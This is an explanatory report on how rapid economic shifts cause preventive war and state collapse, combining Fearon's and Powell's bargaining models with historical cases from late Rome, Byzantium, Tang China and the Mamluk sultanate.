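# Rapid shifts in technology and trade as causes of war and political crisis, and what they suggest about AI

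## How an economic shift can lead to war or collapse, and where speed comes in

The relative wealth and military strength of states change over time. A new sea route can draw trade away from ports on the old one, a new engine can let one country's gunboats steam up another's rivers, and a cheap synthetic substitute can destroy the market for a region's main export. Historians and political scientists have long argued over whether such changes cause wars, revolutions and the fall of empires, and whether quick changes are worse than slow ones. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence, which could change what countries produce and how they fight within a few years.

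A power shift is a change in what two states could each expect to win if they fought. It becomes a power transition when a rising state catches up with the leading one or overtakes it. "Rising" and "declining" are relative, so a country whose economy grows by 2% a year is declining if its rival's grows by 6%. The economic centre of gravity of a political order is the region that produces most of the output, revenue or trade supporting that order. A supplying province is a region, inside or outside a state's borders, that the state's core depends on for food, taxes or goods.

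### Measuring power

Nobody can observe what two states would win in a war they have not fought, so scholars use proxies such as gross domestic product (GDP), population, tax revenue, military spending and army size. These can rank the same two states differently. China lost the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, in which Britain forced it to open its ports, even though its GDP and defence budget were each more than twice Britain's and it had an army of 800,000 against a British expedition of 7,000. Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such gross figures mislead because they count what a country has without subtracting what it must spend on production, feeding its people and keeping order. As a rough measure of what remains, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per head. Britain comes out far ahead by this measure, though its GDP alone never overtook China's.

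Lind (2024) instead started with the countries that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and measured their resources. They often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with a GDP that peaked at about 44% of America's. By this standard China is already a superpower, whereas Beckley's method emphasizes its weaknesses. The two results can be reconciled, because a country may be strong enough to sustain a dangerous rivalry and still be more likely to lose a war. But the date when a challenger overtakes the leader is a poor guide to danger, because it depends on the measure used and a challenger can be dangerous without overtaking the leader.

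Armies depend on tax revenue, and a state can lose a large part of it in a season while the output of the wider region hardly changes. Output also adds to military strength only if a government decides to use it that way. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, yet American governments never treated them as security threats. Both had chosen not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons. Iran's economy was, if anything, declining, but an Iranian bomb would have changed its relations with Washington far more than growth changed Japan's or Germany's.

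### Four routes from an economic shift to a crisis

A government may lose the money or supplies that sustain its army. If an enemy takes a supplying province, or trade moves elsewhere, the government has to find new revenue before its soldiers desert, mutiny or loot. A slow loss leaves time to raise other taxes or shrink the army. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) compares several formal models of internal conflict, one of which fits part of this story. In that model, a government is strong in most years and weak in a few. In a weak year it would willingly grant a rebel region self-rule to avoid a fight, but one year of self-rule is worth less to the rebels than a fair chance of independence. The concessions would have to last, and everyone expects the government to take them back once it recovers, so the rebels fight while it is weak. The danger in this model comes from the expected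 recovery. The model doesn't cover a government that has permanently lost its best province and can't pay its army, so evidence for that case has to come from history.

A declining state may also start a preventive war, attacking while it still has the advantage because it expects to be weaker later. This differs from pre-emptive war, in which a government feels it has no choice but to strike. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that a shift in power need not be complete to create a preventive motive, since even a limited shift can reduce the stronger state's bargaining leverage. Governments with this motive often prefer the other side to take the blame. In 1914 German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

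Sometimes a region loses its livelihood and its politics then turn violent or extreme. A model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Powell also analysed, sets a rich elite against a poor majority. In normal times a coup or a revolution would do those who attempt it more harm than good, but in a severe downturn it becomes worth attempting. If the poor hold power when the downturn comes, they would like to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes for years. But once normal times return, the threat of a coup disappears and the poor no longer have a reason to keep the promise. The rich foresee this and launch the coup. The model clearly explains why bad times topple governments, but it leaves out much of what a ruined region may do instead, such as voting for an extremist party or turning on a minority.

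Finally, rivals may misjudge how the balance of power has changed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to well over 100%, which left little room for a compromise. Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army, which was still largely untested. But they could not tell the Russians, who would have had no reason to believe a boast and could have used any convincing detail to prepare. A fast shift makes such errors more likely because a country's reputation takes time to reflect its actual strength.

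### The commitment problem

Preventive war has given theorists the most trouble of these routes, though it looks the easiest to understand. The difficulty is that war destroys some of what the states are fighting over, so both could do better by settling. Suppose two states dispute a territory whose yearly income is worth 1. The rising state would win a war with probability p = 0.3, and fighting would destroy a fraction d = 0.1 of the income. War is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the rising state and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the declining one, or 0.90 in total. Peace preserves the other 0.10, so any settlement that gives the rising state between 0.27 and 0.37 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would.

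Fearon objected that the usual explanations for war do not show why governments fail to reach such a settlement. No world government stops states from fighting, and a declining state may fear the future, but neither fact explains why the two sides cannot agree on a bargain that spares them the damage of war. The rising state has every reason to offer one, since it does not want to be attacked while it is still weak.

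In his model, the rising state makes a demand in every period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's odds of winning a war jump once, after the first period, and then stay the same. From then on, it will demand as much as its rival will accept without fighting. It may promise beforehand to demand less, but nobody can enforce the promise. This inability to commit to not using its future strength is called the commitment problem. The most the rising state can do to avoid war is to give up everything in the first period, while it is weak. The declining state attacks if getting everything for one period and poor terms ever after is worth less to it than a war now.

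In symbols, war follows when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the jump, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ (delta) is the weight a government gives to a payoff one period away. A patient government has a δ near 1.

In this argument, a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have demanded much better terms over oil. War can also break out when neither side is mistaken or malicious, and both know the odds and want to avoid the damage of war. In 1914, Russian leaders might well have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been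 so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thought the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war that year, but doubted that it caused the war by itself.

The argument also suggests that a rising state may escape attack if it can give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

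### Powell's condition

Fearon treated the loss from war as happening once, while the benefits at stake continue forever. A one-time loss hardly matters to very patient governments, so almost any rise in the other side's chances of winning would justify a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell instead assumed that war destroys a fraction d of the whole stream of benefits, so the loss still matters to patient governments. He also showed more generally that war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than the amount saved by keeping the peace.

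The simplest case shows where this comes from. Let the rising state's chance of winning go up once, from p to p + Δ.

- By fighting now, the declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year on average.
- By waiting, it gets at best everything this year. After that, it gets at most what the rising state could not take by force, which is 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year.
- For patient governments the one good year counts for next to nothing. The declining state therefore fights if (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d.

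The left side is the value of the shift, reduced by what a war would destroy, and the right side is the cost of war. If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a sudden rise of a little over 11 percentage points in the rival's chances is enough to meet the condition. If it would destroy half, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a change in probability. Meeting the condition guarantees war however the two sides bargain, but war may still happen when it isn't met, for this or some other reason.

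Powell found that the same mechanism can operate even without economic growth. If striking first brings a large military advantage, a government that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike, and so accepts a sudden shift in power against itself. If the disputed territory is itself a source of strength, as Czechoslovakia's was in the Munich crisis of 1938, one concession can shift the balance of power and invite the next demand. Gradual concessions are safer, and in Fearon's analysis of bargaining over such territory, war never occurs as long as each small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly.

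### A worked example

Economic shifts rarely come in one jump, so the following example spreads the same shift over time. The arithmetic is this report's own and extends Powell's bound. The rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over n years. War destroys a tenth of the prize, and a payoff one year away is worth 95% of the same payoff today (δ = 0.95).

Let the rising state be as generous as it possibly can and give up everything for all n years. Once the climb is over it can secure 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year by force, so the declining state cannot count on more than the rest. War is certain in the model if

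(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δⁿ(p + Δ)(1 − d), that is, if 0.63 > 1 − 0.63 × 0.95ⁿ.

The table compares the two sides of this inequality, in yearly averages, for a cheap war and a very destructive one.

| Years the climb takes | Most the declining state can get by waiting, d = 0.1 (war now brings 0.63) | Most it can get by waiting, d = 0.5 (war now brings 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
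| 10 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

With the less destructive war, fighting is better than waiting if the climb takes ten years or less. If it takes eleven years or more, war is no longer guaranteed, though this does not prove that peace will hold. With the more destructive war, waiting is better in every row of the table, and no speed guarantees war.

Governments' patience matters as much as how destructive the war would be. If they give next year's payoff 99% of the weight of this year's, the less destructive war is certain for any rise in power that takes up to 52 years. If they give it only 80%, the limit falls to two years. Far-sighted governments are the ones that start preventive wars, because short-sighted ones would enjoy the good years and leave the consequences to their successors. Whether a decade counts as fast therefore depends on how much leaders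 care about the future and how much a war would destroy.

The figures also depend on who sets the terms. The table assumes that the rising state is extremely generous. Suppose it instead behaves as in Fearon's model, dictating terms every year and leaving its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. With the same numbers, war then breaks out if the climb takes eighteen years or fewer, and even a war that would destroy half the prize breaks out if the climb takes five years or fewer. Making war more destructive narrows the range of dangerous speeds under both assumptions, but it removes the danger altogether only if the rising state is generous.

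### Whether real shifts are fast enough

Powell himself doubted that economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause war in this way. He repeated the doubt in 2004, though he admitted that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. The worked example shows why speed matters. Powell's condition considers one year at a time, so the climb from 0.3 to 0.7 guarantees war only if it finishes within three years. But a declining state can look further ahead than next year, and if it considers the whole climb, the limit rises to ten years. Krainin (2015) reached a similar conclusion in a formal amendment to these models, in which slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

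One economic cause of war that needs no fast shift is the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that he feared the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then, he wrote, have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. Powell treats the letter as an example of a separate problem, in which a state that must pay for deterrence every year may come to prefer one attempt to remove the threat by war, even if the balance of power is not changing.

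Monteiro and Debs describe another, in which the attacker is instead the weaker state, which may even be rising. It needs raw materials or markets that a stronger state can shut off. The stronger state cannot credibly promise to leave them open, because it fears what the weaker one would do with the growth. The weaker state expects to lose much of what it produces, so it invests too little, which makes peace wasteful. War can follow if that waste is greater than the losses from fighting. The weaker state would normally do better to wait until it was stronger, as the models of Fearon and Powell predict. But the less military power it has, the worse the terms it can get in peace, and the more it could gain from breaking the stronger state's hold on its supplies. Monteiro and Debs expect the risk to be highest where the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence and no trade institutions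 restrain the stronger one.

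## Empires that lost the provinces that fed and paid for them: Rome, Constantinople and Tang China

A state may also lose a source of supply outright, and then be unable to pay for an army to win it back. This happened to three large empires between the fifth and eighth centuries. The western Roman Empire lost Carthage and its richest African provinces in 439, and after 476 there was no emperor in Italy. The eastern Roman Empire, ruled from Constantinople, lost Egypt for good in 642 but lasted until 1453. In China, the Tang dynasty lost control of the northeast after a general rebelled in 755, but kept the throne until 907.

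Armies took all three supplying provinces while their farms and towns were still productive. The empires lost their revenue through war rather than slow economic decline, and the loss made it harder to raise soldiers for the next war.

### What Africa supplied

In the fourth century the city of Rome had perhaps a million people, far more than the farms around it could feed. Under a system called the annona, the state collected some of its taxes in grain and oil and shipped them to the capital, where many citizens received free bread. Egypt and Africa had both supplied the city. After Constantine founded Constantinople in 330, the government sent Egypt's grain there instead, and Rome came to rely on Africa (Goodyear 2019, *North Africa's Place in the Mediterranean Economy of Late Antiquity*). The land around Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, was also the wealthiest part of the western empire,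 and von Rummel (2011) describes it as productive and well governed just before the Vandal invasion. Its taxes in gold helped pay for armies in Italy and Gaul.

The Vandals had crossed the Rhine in the winter of 406–407 and settled in Spain. In 429 their king, Gaiseric, took them across to Africa. A later bishop put their number at 80,000, including children and the old. Jones's *Later Roman Empire* estimates from this figure that they had about 25,000 fighting men. The Romans had some 23,000 field troops in North Africa, but these were really garrison soldiers, scattered over seven provinces and busy with the Moors.

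Roman politics made matters worse. In *Gaiseric*, part of a history written more than a century later, Procopius says that the general Aetius tricked Boniface, the commander in Africa, into believing that the court meant to destroy him, and that Boniface then invited the Vandals in. The story may be embroidered, but the Vandals did defeat Boniface, and did so again after reinforcements had come from both Rome and Constantinople. A truce held until October 439, when Gaiseric seized Carthage. In 442 the emperor Valentinian III recognised Gaiseric's rule over the richest provinces and got back Numidia and Mauretania Sitifensis, which lay further west and were in poor condition.

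African farming and trade survived the change of ruler. Potters went on exporting their red tableware across the Mediterranean, and Gaiseric agreed to send some tribute to Italy. But the Roman government no longer received African taxes automatically. Merchants could still sell African grain in Italy, but somebody now had to pay for it, and the gold that had once gone to Roman soldiers stayed in Africa.

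### From lost taxes to lost soldiers

The best-known attempt to express this loss in soldiers is Peter Heather's in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), which Energy Skeptic's *Book Review* excerpts at length. Heather began with the two provinces that the Vandals gave back, which were so damaged that the government cut their taxes to one-eighth of the old level. This cut revenue by 106,200 solidi a year (the solidus was a gold coin struck at 72 to the Roman pound). An infantryman cost about 6 solidi a year and a cavalryman 10.5, so the lost revenue would have paid for about 18,000 infantry or 10,000 cavalry.

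Jones's tax figures make it possible to check this. Before the invasion, Numidia paid 33,600 solidi and 9,600 soldiers' rations, and Mauretania Sitifensis paid 40,000 solidi. The government valued a ration at 4 solidi in 445, so the total is 112,000 solidi, seven-eighths of which is 98,000. The two provinces also owed 2,000 allowances of horse fodder, which would account for most of the difference.

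Heather estimated that the taxes lost with the whole of North Africa would have paid for nearly 40,000 infantry. This figure is much less certain, because it includes a guess at what the richer provinces around Carthage had paid. Even so, it is very large compared with the western field army, which had about 113,000 men on paper around 425. Only the armies of Italy, with nearly 30,000 men, and Gaul, with about 35,000, were big enough to take on one of the invading peoples.

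The calculation also assumes that a soldier cost only 6 solidi and that the army bore the entire cut. Estimates of the Roman military budget around 400 work out at about 12 solidi a man. The army took about two-thirds of revenue, so it might have borne only two-thirds of the loss. With both changes, the government could have supported about 13,000 fewer infantry after losing Africa, which is a third of Heather's figure but still more than two-fifths of the size of the army of Italy.

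### The emergency laws

Valentinian's ministers reacted quickly. In March 440 they gave eastern traders special permission to bring food to Rome and called up recruits, and in June they allowed civilians to carry arms, because nobody knew where the Vandal fleet would land. They also tried to raise money. A law of January 440 cancelled special tax exemptions, and another in June was meant to stop collectors from taking an extra cut. In 441 the government began taxing church land and the emperor's privileged tenants in full, and made the greatest landowners share the cost of roads, walls and weapons.

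In 444 the western Roman government added a permanent tax of one twenty-fourth on all sales. Valentinian III admitted in a law that year that his revenues could not feed and clothe his existing troops, let alone the recruits he was enrolling.

The government could also pay soldiers in land. Jones thought the shortage of money probably explained why it settled several groups of barbarian allies in Gaul in the 440s. The settlement of the Visigoths there a generation earlier suggests that this relieved an immediate shortage at the expense of future revenue. The state no longer had to feed the Visigoths, but their land seems to have been free of tax.

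Heather thought the west had little room to raise the money elsewhere. *The Buoyant but Plateaued Economy* (2009) quotes him describing fourth-century farming as flourishing but already near its maximum output in many provinces, with no quick way to produce more. Jones put more of the blame on the government, which had given the rich tax exemptions for years and began to cancel them only once the crisis had arrived. Even in 450, under pressure from the senate, Valentinian wrote off all arrears up to 447.

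The eastern government cut back the privileges of wealthy landowners in 430, a decade before the west tried it. It also allowed its tax collectors smaller fees. Officials in Italy took 2 solidi on each unit of taxable land in 458, whereas an eastern edict, probably from the end of the century, allowed one twenty-fourth of a solidus. If the units were comparable, the Italian fee was 48 times as high. Farm output may have been near its limit, as Heather argued, but some of what Italian taxpayers paid never reached the treasury.

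### Three failed expeditions

The western empire could fully replace its lost African revenue only by retaking Africa. The two empires gathered a joint force with 1,100 ships in Sicily in 440–441, but it never sailed for Africa because the Huns attacked the Balkans and Constantinople needed its troops back. In 460 the western emperor Majorian assembled another fleet in Spain, but the Vandals captured or destroyed it before it could leave.

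The largest attempt came in 468, and the eastern emperor Leo paid for most of it. By the account Jones followed, Leo spent 65,000 pounds of gold and 700,000 pounds of silver, everything the eastern treasuries had saved. Procopius puts the cost at 130,000 pounds and the army at about 100,000 men, though modern estimates of the army are nearer 30,000. The commander, Basiliscus, anchored some forty miles from Carthage and gave Gaiseric five days to prepare peace terms. Gaiseric used the time to gather his ships, then sent burning vessels into the Roman fleet.

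The gold alone was worth 4.68 million solidi. At 6 solidi a man each year, it would have paid the 40,000 infantry in Heather's estimate for more than nineteen years.

The east could survive such a disaster because it still taxed Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt, though it was short of money for decades. In the 470s the senate told Leo's successor, Zeno, that there wasn't enough money to pay both Gothic armies in the Balkans and that he must choose between them. The west had no comparable revenue. In 476 the barbarian soldiers serving in Italy demanded land there. When the government refused, their leader Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy, a boy called Romulus Augustulus.

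### Was the western empire already failing?

Some historians think the loss of Africa gets too much of the blame for the western empire's collapse. Guy Halsall's *Barbarian Migrations and the Roman West* (2007) treats Roman politics as the main cause. It argues that civil wars and the emperors' neglect of Gaul broke the ties between the court and provincial elites, and that barbarian groups were able to settle because the state was already disintegrating.

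The army lists support at least part of this. Jones compared the western field army in about the year 425 with that of 395. The later army had about 180 regiments, of which only about 85 had belonged to it thirty years before. Most of the others were frontier garrisons that the government had moved into the field army. In Gaul, only 21 of the 58 regiments were old ones. Jones concluded that the field army had lost nearly half its strength before the Vandals reached Africa.

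Revenue had fallen too. The government had lost Britain and control of much of Spain. In 413, after the Visigoths left Italy, it cut the land tax in the south and centre to a fifth of its former level, and in 418 to a seventh or a ninth in some districts.

Aetius recovered a good deal of ground in the 430s, but largely with Hunnic troops, which makes his success weaker evidence that the west could still be saved. There are no conscription laws from those years, and Jones suspected that the regular army had been allowed to run down. The Huns then turned from allies into enemies at almost the same time as Carthage fell, so the effects of the two events cannot be neatly separated.

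Africa mattered so much because earlier losses had left it, by 439, as the west's last large source of revenue outside Italy. If the western government had still controlled all of Gaul, Spain and Britain, it might have survived the loss of Carthage, as the east later survived worse losses. The west was already in decline when it lost Africa, and the loss took away the revenue it needed to recover.

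### Egypt and the survival of Constantinople

Constantinople relied on Egypt for grain and revenue, as Rome had relied on Africa. In the 530s the emperor Justinian expected Egypt to send eight million measures of wheat a year, probably enough to feed well over half a million people. Modern estimates, which owe much to Michael Hendy's *Studies in the Byzantine Monetary Economy* (1985), often put Egypt's share of the eastern empire's revenue at about a third. They rest on a handful of surviving figures, so the true share could have been somewhat higher or lower.

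The empire lost Egypt twice. The Persians invaded after taking Syria and Palestine, and they captured Alexandria around 619. They left a decade later, after the emperor Heraclius had beaten them in a long war. An Arab army entered Egypt at the end of 639, and the last imperial troops sailed from Alexandria in September 642.

The first loss forced the government to make cuts it never reversed. In 615, with Syria gone, it introduced a new silver coin and used it to pay official salaries at half the old rate. In 618 it began charging for the bread that citizens of Constantinople had received free since the fourth century, and a few months later it stopped the distribution. Heraclius borrowed the churches' gold and silver plate in 622 and melted it down to make coins. When an official tried to raise the price of bread from 3 copper coins to 8 in 626, crowds rioted and the government gave way.

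Constantinople adapted to the loss of Egyptian grain mainly by shrinking. Plague had been reducing its population since 542, and by the early eighth century the city may have had well under 100,000 people, down from several hundred thousand under Justinian. A city that size could live on grain from Thrace, the Black Sea coast and Sicily.

Paying the army was harder. The historian John Haldon estimates that by about 700 the empire had lost around three-quarters of both its territory and its revenue. From the late 630s the field armies retreated from Syria and Armenia into Asia Minor, where the government spread them over the countryside. Local people supplied much of their food and equipment directly, so less gold had to go to the capital as tax and back to the armies as wages. Cash pay became smaller and less frequent. A tenth-century imperial handbook describes an old practice of paying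 the provincial armies in rotation, each only once every four years.

Most historians now think that the system of soldiers farming hereditary plots grew out of emergency measures over several generations, though they disagree about the details. Earlier historians credited it to a single reform by Heraclius. Many lead seals survive from the officials who ran state warehouses in the later seventh century. Hendy connected these warehouses with the sale of arms to soldiers, while Haldon thinks the officials collected weapons and supplies as a tax in kind. Either way, the state found a way to keep an army with far less gold.

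Cheaper soldiers would not have been enough to save the eastern empire without some luck and good geography. The Taurus mountains slowed Arab invasions of Asia Minor, and the walls of Constantinople protected the government and its treasury. The Arabs also fought two civil wars, in 656–661 and 680–692, which gave the empire time to recover. But the east also accepted a permanently smaller budget and rebuilt its army to fit, which the west had not done.

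### The Tang court after An Lushan

The Tang emperors lost their province to one of their own generals, An Lushan. By the 740s most Chinese troops served under permanent commanders on the frontiers. An held three commands in the northeast at once, with more than 180,000 of the roughly 490,000 frontier soldiers. He marched south in December 755 and took the eastern capital, Luoyang, within weeks and the western capital, Chang'an, by the following summer.

 

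The court won the war in 763, but to end the fighting it let several rebel generals keep their armies and territories in Hebei, the plain around and south of modern Beijing. These governors appointed their own officials, kept the taxes they collected and often passed their posts on to their sons.

The government's registers listed 8.9 million households and 52.9 million people in 755, but only 2.9 million households and 16.9 million people in 764. Many people certainly died, in battle and from hunger, but others were alive and no longer registered. The registers covered only taxpayers and their families, the Hebei governors had stopped sending in returns, local offices had lost their records, and millions of refugees had moved to places where no official had listed them. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) nevertheless includes the full difference, 36 million, in a table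 of history's worst atrocities.

The fall in the registered population seems to reflect missing records. The average registered household had 5.9 members before the war and 5.8 after it. If two-thirds of the people had died, the surviving families would probably have been much smaller. By 839 the registers were back up to about 5 million households, though the court had not recovered Hebei.

The main taxes depended on household registers, so the treasury lost the revenue from an unregistered household whether its members had died or were still alive. The court needed a tax that didn't depend on the registers. In 758 it made salt a state monopoly and raised the price from 10 copper coins a measure to 110. Officials bought salt from producers at the saltworks and resold it to merchants with the tax included in the price. Everyone who bought salt paid the tax, registered or not, and the state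 had to supervise only a limited number of saltworks.

Under the finance minister Liu Yan, yearly income from salt rose from about 600,000 strings of a thousand coins each to more than 6 million strings by 779, when it made up about half of the court's cash revenue. Liu used some of the money to repair the canals and hire professional boatmen, who carried as much as 1.1 million bushel-sized loads of Yangtze grain north each year. In 780 the court replaced the old taxes on registered adults with one based on property, and gave each province a quota.

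The new system relied on a small part of the empire. In 807 the official Li Jifu reported that the court depended on eight circuits in the south and southeast, with 1.44 million households, to support more than 830,000 soldiers, or fewer than two households for each soldier. Disruption on the canals could therefore quickly threaten the court. In 783 soldiers passing through Chang'an mutinied over bad rations and drove out the emperor Dezong. Three years later the capital's granaries were empty and the guards were close to revolt. When news came that rice had arrived from the south, Dezong is said to have told his son that they would live.

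### Speed and substitutes

The table sets the three losses side by side.

| Province lost | Time taken | Main substitutes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Africa | Ten years from the landing to the fall of Carthage | Fewer exemptions, a sales tax, land for soldiers | No emperor in Italy after 37 years |
| Byzantine Egypt | About three years for the Arab conquest | Lower pay, supplies in kind, a smaller capital | The empire survived for eight centuries |
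| Northeastern China | Weeks for the revolt, eight years of war | Salt monopoly, Yangtze grain, a new property tax | The dynasty survived for 144 years after the war |

These three cases suggest that the speed of a loss matters mainly in relation to the time needed to replace what was lost, though three cases cannot settle the matter and the states differed in many other ways. The Tang lost their province fastest but survived the loss, while the western empire had the longest warning and did worst. The Tang took about twenty years to build up the salt revenue. They got through the first of those years by hiring Uighur cavalry and stripping the northwestern frontier of troops, which let the Tibetans overrun it and briefly occupy Chang'an in 763.

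A government can also make up for lost money more easily than lost goods. It can halve salaries in a day, as Heraclius did, but it cannot create a new grain region that quickly. Similarly, a country cut off from Taiwan's chips today could not build advanced factories in a few months. Constantinople could reach Thrace and Sicily by sea. Sicily was also Rome's nearest alternative, but the Vandals raided it so badly that Valentinian had to cut its taxes to a seventh of their former level in 440.

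The later Tang offers a further test, because the dynasty eventually lost its substitute source of revenue too. High salt prices had encouraged smuggling, and smugglers led the great rebellions that began in the 870s. One of them, Huang Chao, marched through the south and took Chang'an at the end of 880. The court returned after his defeat, but commanders in the Yangtze region and along the canals now kept the revenue, as those in Hebei had done since 763. This time the court had no other rich region to tax. The emperors came to depend on whichever general held the capital, and in 907 one of them took the throne.

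## New sea routes, silver and steam power, 1498 to 1860

Rome, Constantinople and the Tang lost their richest provinces to armies. A state can also lose income when merchants switch to another route or imports fall, and historians have explained the fall of two more governments this way. The Portuguese opened a sea route from Europe to India in 1498, and the Mamluk Sultanate of Egypt and Syria, which lived partly off the older route through the Red Sea, fell to the Ottomans in 1517. China's silver imports dropped in the early 1640s, and the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. In both cases, the timing supports the explanation better than the figures do. The economic shift behind Britain's defeat of China in 1839–1842 was enormous, but it had been under way for decades before China's rulers felt its military effect.

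### Pepper by way of the Cape

In the 1490s most of Europe's pepper travelled by ship from India to Jedda, the port of Mecca, and then by boat and camel to Cairo and Alexandria, where Venetian merchants bought it. The Mamluk sultans, who ruled through an army of former slaves, taxed this trade and sold spices of their own. Munro (2006), in *South German Silver, European Textiles, and Venetian Trade with the Levant*, cites an estimate that Venice bought about 500,000 gold ducats' worth of goods a year in Mamluk lands, four-fifths of it spices and dyes. Venice may have paid for two-thirds of its purchases in silver.

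Vasco da Gama sailed around the Cape of Good Hope and reached southern India in May 1498. On a second voyage, in 1502, he hunted ships bound for the Red Sea. He burned one that carried pilgrims and the sultan's commercial agent in Calicut, the main pepper port, killing more than two hundred people.

*News on the Bulaq* (Apellániz 2016) describes a list of ships that a clerk in Cairo leaked to a Venetian agent the following April. Fifty-three ships had reached Jedda that season, 22 of them from Calicut and nine from as far away as Malacca in Malaya. The old route was therefore still busy, though the Venetians bought much less pepper that year than in the late 1490s. In March 1504 another agent wrote from Alexandria that fear of capture was keeping ocean-going ships from sailing. The merchants knew that a large change was under way but could not tell how it would end. Their firm's agent in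 the Low Countries expected Portuguese spices to cost at least as much as Venetian ones and to be harder to get.

The sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, sent a fleet to India, and the Portuguese destroyed it off Diu, in Gujarat, in February 1509. They then took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515, as History Today's *Portugal, the Mamluks, and the Age of Discovery* recounts. But their attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so they never held a port from which they could close the Red Sea.

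### The Mamluk treasury and the Ottoman army

The Ottomans invaded the Mamluk sultanate in 1516. In August they destroyed Sultan al-Ghawri's army and killed him at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria. They entered Cairo in January 1517 and finished the conquest by April. Mujani (2007) argues in *Some notes on the Portuguese and Frankish pirates during the Mamluk period* that the Portuguese had by then deprived the sultanate of an indispensable source of revenue and made its remaining trade more expensive to protect. Al-Ghawri badly needed Venetian silver because Mamluk soldiers expected a large payment from each new sultan and might rebel without it, but after 1501 he had to accept copper instead.

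The treasury's loss depended partly on how much of the pepper belonged to the sultan. One estimate for the later fifteenth century puts his share at about a tenth of what the Venetians shipped from Alexandria, while Apellániz thinks his agents sold a substantial share between 1484 and 1506. Either way, spices only supplemented the sultanate's main income, which came from land (Fuess 2022, *The Urgent Need for Cash*). Soldiers had traditionally lived on the taxes of estates that the sultan assigned to them, but by the early sixteenth century about 42 percent of the farmland belonged to religious and family endowments, and he could not easily hand that land to soldiers.

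The sultans were also short of money well before da Gama sailed. *The Financial Reforms of Sultan Qāytbāy* (Igarashi 2009) traces a deep fiscal and military crisis to wars on the northern frontier that began in the mid-fifteenth century. In January 1491, during a war with the Ottomans, the sultan Qaytbay told the chief judges that his treasury was empty. He asked for a special tax equal to a year's income from property and endowments in Cairo, and they agreed to seven months' income. In January 1498, four months before the Portuguese reached India, his son ordered each senior commander to maintain thirty more men with no extra money.

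Fuess suspects that the sultans deliberately encouraged endowments, in imitation of the Ottomans, because endowments brought in cash through sales and special taxes. Cash mattered more than before because the Ottomans had large numbers of paid infantry with firearms and cannon. The sultans had been trying to raise infantry units since Qaytbay's time, but these never matched the Ottoman ones, so Infoplease's *Mamluk* is too simple in attributing the Mamluks' defeat to their preference for cavalry and hand-to-hand fighting.

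The Mamluk sultanate would probably have faced the same Ottoman invasion, with much the same army, even if da Gama had never sailed to India. The lost pepper revenue made its bad finances worse for about fifteen years, and this may help explain why the Mamluks, who had fought the Ottomans to a draw between 1485 and 1491, were defeated 25 years later. But the Ottomans had changed more. Their victory over Safavid Iran at Chaldiran in 1514 freed their army to turn south. They also benefited from treachery at Marj Dabiq, where the Mamluk governor of Aleppo deserted in the middle of the battle. When advisers urged the last sultan, Tumanbay, to tax endowments and pensions to pay for the defence of Egypt, he refused.

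### Venice and the price of pepper

The Red Sea trade recovered under the new Ottoman rulers. Before the Portuguese interfered, Venice had shipped about 1.15 million pounds of pepper a year from Alexandria. The average for 1560–1564 was 1.31 million pounds, 14% more. These are isolated figures, and trade was poor in the decades between them, but other evidence also points to a revival. Casale's *The Ottoman administration of the Spice trade in the sixteenth-century red sea* describes how Ottoman officials worked to bring it about. By the end of the 1560s they had a uniform system of taxes on private merchants and a network of agents trading for the sultan.

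O'Rourke and Williamson (2009), in *Did Vasco da Gama matter for European markets?*, found that da Gama's voyages around the Cape had a major effect on European spice markets. Earlier historians had noticed that spice prices in Europe did not obviously fall after 1500. But most other prices rose during the sixteenth century, so an unchanged price for pepper meant that pepper was becoming cheaper relative to other goods. O'Rourke and Williamson therefore compared spice prices with the general price level before and after 1503, the year da Gama returned from his second voyage. They explained the effect with a simple model of how prices fall when a monopoly gets a competitor.

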